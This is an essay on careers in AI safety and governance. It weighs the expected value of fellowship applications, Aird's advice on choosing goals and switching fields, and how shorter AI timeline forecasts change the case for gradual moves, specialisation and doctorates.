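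Twenty independent applications with a 3% chance each give a 46% chance of at least one offer. At GovAI's overall rate of 0.45%, the chance is about 9%. An individual's chance can be far from the average. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships, at least a few of which did not fill all their places. This may mean suitable applicants are scarcer than the totals suggest. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, similarly says that many applicants have great credentials but lack the particular skills or knowledge of the field that a role needs. He also thinks organisations are often short of managers to take on more people.

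Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* includes a calculator to help people decide. The calculator multiplies the chance of acceptance by what the applicant would gain, which is the stipend plus the fellowship's personal and altruistic value, minus the income given up. It then adds £10 for what the applicant learns and subtracts the cost of their time. The first three rows below are Pivotal's fictional cases. The last uses the undergraduate's case with GovAI's overall acceptance rate and £12,000 salary.

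| Applicant | Chance | Gain if accepted | Cost of applying | Net expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, 4 hours | 2% | £12,500 | £80 | +£180 |
| Early-career professional, 3 hours | 10% | £1,500 | £180 | −£20 |
| Early-career professional, 2 hours | 10% | £1,500 | £120 | +£40 |
| Undergraduate applying to GovAI, 4 hours | 0.45% | £17,000 | £80 | about +£7 |

The results depend heavily on an invented figure, the £8,000 or £10,000 for personal and altruistic value, and also on the hours spent applying. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on a single MATS application that ended without an offer. Seventeen of those hours went on the general and mentor-specific forms, before any test. At 17 hours, the undergraduate in the first row would lose £80 on average. Pivotal has cut its main form to under an hour, plus 15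 to 30 minutes per mentor, because it recognised how much time applications take.

A commenter on the calculator objected that in a very competitive pool, a few exceptional people may each have a good chance and everyone else almost none. People already applying as much as they can would be giving up another application with better odds, and perhaps an interview they would learn from. The commenter also found repeated rejection demotivating. Pivotal suggested valuing the time more highly, perhaps at £200 an hour for someone unemployed who hates applying. At that rate, the undergraduate's four hours cost £800, and applying is no longer worthwhile by the calculator's measure.

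Competition also makes each early rejection less informative. If it cut the first-stage pass rate from 30% to 6% for good fits and from 10% to 2% for poor fits, ten rejections would lower a 50% prior probability of being a good fit to about 40%, rather than 7%. A single pass would still raise it to 75%, but passes would be much rarer.

AI-written applications probably make the early stages even less informative. Recruiters in the 2026 interviews reported seeing more of them, along with CVs that matched the job description suspiciously well. One recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs. In another organisation's work trials, people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. This supports Aird's view that offers are hard to predict and work tests are informative. But fewer applicants now reach a work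 test, and those who do can face a long process. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team.

Aird's rule therefore works best where the form is short or the applicant has a realistic chance of reaching a work test. Someone sending out 20 applications now could save time by reusing answers, as yeedrag did, and could include some less famous employers where they are more likely to get an interview. An applicant who hears nothing after ten first-round forms has learned very little about whether they would be good at the work.

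## Choosing a direction and moving into AI governance

In the 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, Aird suggested a two-step way to decide what kinds of work to aim for. People would first discard most options, because those would do little good or some harm, and then choose among the rest mainly by personal fit.

Aird valued technical AI safety, AI governance and work on biological risks about equally, and thought people should choose between them based on fit. Within AI governance, he would narrow the goals to about 25 and again choose based on fit. Later in the interview he said 50, or "maybe top 30". His survey had only 53 goals, so narrowing to 50 would remove almost none of them, and 25 or 30 is more useful.

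Personal fit can't replace the first step of ruling out bad options, because someone who drafts legislation well could write a bill to speed up AI development as easily as one to fund safety research. But once the bad options are gone, Aird thought, differences between people matter more than differences between the remaining goals, which even experts rank inconsistently.

Each goal also has room for people in different roles. Better cybersecurity, for example, needs researchers, policy staff and public advocates. Nationality and location also affect which work suits someone. Aird has British and Australian ties but hardly any American ones, so he was poorly placed for a US national security job. Someone living in India might do useful work there that a foreign funder would struggle to get started just by providing money.

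The survey deliberately left out field building (recruiting and training people) and most forecasting. Aird saw less need to ask about field building because he thought a larger and more expert community was obviously valuable. Running a training programme is therefore also worth considering for someone who would be very good at it.

### Choosing as if from scratch

Most people use forward chaining, which means starting from what they already do and asking how it could help with AI risk. Backward chaining means starting from the problem, working out what would solve it, and only then looking for a part they could do. Aird recommended both, because people who only chain forward tend to shift their current topic only slightly towards AI risk. That work may be far less valuable than something they never considered.

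Luca, one of the hosts, described a student who had written a master's thesis on Facebook's recommendation algorithms and had three months free for an internship. Luca asked whether the student should work on one of Aird's ten favourite questions for interns or on how the thesis topic relates to existential risk.

Forward chaining might lead the student to study how AI systems could manipulate people through what they see online. Backward chaining might start with a company releasing a dangerous model that no outsider had checked. That leads to third-party audits, where experience studying a platform's algorithms could be useful, and to chip monitoring, where the thesis doesn't help. The student can then compare all three options.

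Aird's answer was less strict than his general warning. He thought recommendation algorithms were close enough to AI risk that there was a good chance the student should build on the thesis. But he wanted the student to look at the top 30 or so goals first, and to check whether the familiar topic was a much better fit.

In Aird's 15-minute exercise for this, people imagine that all their current projects have stopped but that they keep their skills and knowledge. They then ask what they would do next, working backwards from what the field needs. The answer may be what they were already doing. Aird complained that people usually ask whether they can justify carrying on, which is a much easier test than whether carrying on is their best option.

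He thought students were especially likely to get this wrong. An undergraduate who has spent half a degree on a subject may feel committed to it, but they have only a little expertise and could probably gain as much in another field within three years, or sooner with some focus. They also know only that they are good at what they have tried, and may be just as good at several things they haven't.

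Aird would have a 50-year-old who leads a field, unlike a student, compare how much better they are at their present work with how much more valuable the alternative is. As an invented example, suppose a year of competent work does 1 unit of good on someone's present topic and 5 on a top goal. A student who is 20% better than competent at the present topic does 1.2 units a year by staying and 5 by moving. A leader who is ten times as good does 10 by staying and 5 by moving. If the top goal were worth 20 times as much as the present topic, even the leader would do more good by moving.

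Experts who stay in their field can still help by working on the parts most relevant to AI risk or by explaining the field's lessons to people who work on AI. Aird's team regularly consulted mainstream specialists. He guessed that for each goal in the survey, at least 30 people, and probably far more, knew much more about it than he did.

### Switching fully, but safely

Luca argued for a gradual move. Entering a field you know almost nothing about is frightening, particularly without the support of a fellowship or internship. Starting where your old field overlaps with the new one gives you something to contribute while you learn.

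Aird was sceptical of gradual moves into a new field, mainly because of the time they take. He accepted that some people should stay put and that others should deliberately work between two fields. But he thought many people move gradually because they are scared, or wrongly believe they couldn't manage a full move. AI governance was young and its analyses were fairly shallow, so a fair number of newcomers could reach the front of some part of it quickly. Fin, the other host, pointed out that Aird had been a high school maths teacher only three years earlier. Aird is only one success, and the field has since grown about fivefold, so a newcomer now has more to read and more rivals. But new policy questions keep appearing, and nobody has been working on those for long.

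Aird suggests that people making a full switch keep their current job, and so their income, until they have a new position to go to. Meanwhile, they can apply widely, read, go to conferences and try small projects at weekends. Those who can afford it might also cut their hours a little. This answers much of Luca's worry, since they prepare gradually even though the change of job is sudden. It is harder for people with children or long shifts, who may not have free weekends.

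Doing the weekend projects alone can also have drawbacks. Aird has warned that working entirely alone on research is often bad for people's happiness, productivity and learning, and he recommends finding a mentor or at least someone to check in with regularly.

For background reading, he suggested this order:

1. Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" blog series, for the reasons to care about existential risk and AI.
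2. Sam Clarke's overview of the longtermist AI governance landscape, a much shorter guide to the kinds of work and the organisations doing it.
3. His own survey of intermediate goals, and then the interview itself.
4. The governance course from AI Safety Fundamentals, which he considered probably the best structured reading list in the field, preferably taken with a group and a facilitator.
5. A large collection of resources compiled by someone at the Centre for the Governance of AI, to dip into as needed.

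Aird told people to apply for things while they read. Much of the field's work was unpublished because it was sensitive or its authors never finished polishing it, so newcomers also needed contacts.

The second and third items are now the most dated. The newer advice from 80,000 Hours recommends much the same route. Qureshi, who interviewed co-founder Benjamin Todd for the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, summarises Todd's plan for moving into AI risk work within months. It starts with 11 readings and a course from BlueDot Impact, the group behind AI Safety Fundamentals. The newcomer then picks a broad type of work, applies widely and produces a real piece of work to show employers. Todd also suggests asking people at the organisations one hopes to join what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate. This applies backward chaining to a particular job, and it could save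 someone a lot of reading that wouldn't help them get hired.

### Specialising or following policy opportunities

People who have switched successfully may still be tempted to move again. Luca suggested that the most important thing might be which policy opportunities are open at the time, so perhaps people should go wherever change has just become possible. For example, US export controls had drawn attention to chips, and GPT-4 was then making governments and the public more willing to talk about extreme risks.

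Aird agreed up to a point. Opportunities close, and people who join a public debate early can influence how everyone frames it, which is harder once there are "ten Netflix documentaries" on the subject. But he compared people who chase every opening to primary school children playing football, who all run after the ball and leave nobody in position. He wanted people to spread out across perhaps 50 subjects and become world-class in them over several years, without feeling they had to drop everything whenever chips were in the news.

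Aird reasoned that researchers can't change direction as easily as funders, who can shift their priorities fairly quickly. A researcher who changes subject every year stays a beginner, when they could have been much better at the job after four years. The opportunity may also pass before a newcomer learns enough to use it. He expected the most important decisions to come later, as the situation gradually became more urgent, and wanted experts ready by then.

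The response to COVID provides a good argument against waiting. Some of the people who mattered most in early 2020 had spent years preparing for a pandemic, but others had no special preparation and were just well placed and quick to act. If AI policy develops through similar emergencies, contacts and the freedom to change plans may matter more than another year of study. A chip specialist who also knows the relevant officials has some of the advantages of both groups. But Aird's argument assumed there would be several years to specialise, which depends on when powerful AI arrives.

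### Forecasts in 2023 and 2026

In 2023, Aird's best guess was that transformative AI, which he compared to the Industrial Revolution, had a roughly 50% chance of arriving by 2040. He wouldn't have been shocked if it came in five years or in 120. In surveys he cited, people working on AI risk gave a 50% chance by about 2042, and machine learning experts by about 2060.

Some forecasters now expect something close to this much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

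Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. Simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

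Others reacted strongly to the same report. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

One report on one company can therefore move these dates a long way. Over three months, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had already moved their forecast for another milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A forecast this changeable is a poor basis for a plan that works only if the date is right. But both changes were towards earlier dates, so it would be odd to keep planning around 2040.

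Todd recommends planning for three scenarios. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview The Cognitive Revolution released on 26 May 2026, he described automated AI research within one to four years, slower progress that leads to very powerful AI by the end of the 2030s, and a long plateau, which he thought increasingly unlikely. He suggested a career horizon of five or ten years because some of the years in which a particular person can do the most good may come after AI reaches human level. His advice came before METR's report, and five years now looks more sensible than ten for someone who accepts the November forecast.

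The right horizon also differs from person to person. In Qureshi's summary, a new graduate has much less influence now than a senior official, so it makes sense for the graduate to bet less heavily on the earliest date.

### How shorter forecasts change the advice

Shorter AI timelines make Aird's impatience with slow transitions look wiser. If the important decisions may come in 2027 or 2028, spending three years moving gradually into the field could use up most of the time a newcomer has to help. But shorter timelines also leave less time to retrain, which makes existing skills more valuable.

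If moving costs the invented student a full year of useful work, it still produces 45 units over ten years, compared with 12 for staying, and 5 over two years, compared with 2.4. Staying is better only if the student has less than about 16 months. But if the new work is just twice as valuable as the old, the move takes two and a half years to pay off. Shorter forecasts therefore support a full switch away from work that hardly matters for AI risk, but weaken the case for leaving work that is already fairly close.

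Long training becomes harder to justify. Todd still defends some of it, and says that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in roughly four or five years. That is slightly optimistic if the person does no useful work while training, because each later year recovers only a fifth of the lost year, so breaking even takes six years including the training. To break even within five years of starting, they would have to become at least 25% more productive, and within three years, at least 50%. A good machine learning course might help that much for someone who can't yet read the technical papers. Todd also says that people can often transfer into policy within a year.

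A doctorate is a much larger bet. Aird accepted that some people should do one, but he had met many who drifted towards it because they didn't know what else to do. He also pointed out that a lot can happen in four years. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, covers a June 2026 talk in which the Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein went further, arguing that if human-level AI arrives within three years, the path from doctorate to tenure is no longer the safe choice, and a single prompt to a new model may soon surpass two years of a researcher's work.

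People who defend doctorates reply that students are already working in the field during those four years. Much of a doctorate resembles a junior research job, and some students publish important work in their second year. Some careers require the degree, or nearly do. The supervisor, the topic and the student's temperament can also matter more than a change in the forecast for powerful AI, and if there is an even chance that it arrives by some date, there is also an even chance that it arrives later.

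How much this last point matters depends on when the useful years fall. Suppose someone thinks they have a 50% chance of three more useful years, a 25% chance of ten and a 25% chance of thirty. Starting work now gives an average of 11.5 useful years. A four-year doctorate that produces nothing useful leaves an average of 8, so to compensate it has to make each later year about 44% more valuable, which is demanding but possible. If nearly all of the person's impact would come in the final year before the change, the doctorate has a 50% chance of missing that year and must double their effectiveness to break even. Useful research during the doctorate lowers both required gains, while the skills they could have learned in a job raise them.

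Anyone considering a doctorate mainly as a way into AI governance should first find out whether they can enter the field without one. The case for a doctorate is much better for people who have a strong supervisor, want a career that requires the degree, and can work on a relevant question from the first year.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued in July that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although jobs will change radically and people will have to adapt. If he is right, deep expertise and gradual moves keep much of their value. But his argument is about employment, and policymakers could face urgent decisions about dangerous systems long before most jobs disappear.

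The November forecast weakens Aird's advice to specialise for several years more than any of his other advice. Becoming world-class at something by 2030 is little use if governments make the main decisions in 2027. Someone can still specialise more narrowly by spending six months learning one policy problem thoroughly, such as how an outside auditor would check a company's most capable model, and getting to know the officials who would use the answer. If AI develops more slowly than expected, they can keep going and become the specialist Aird wanted.
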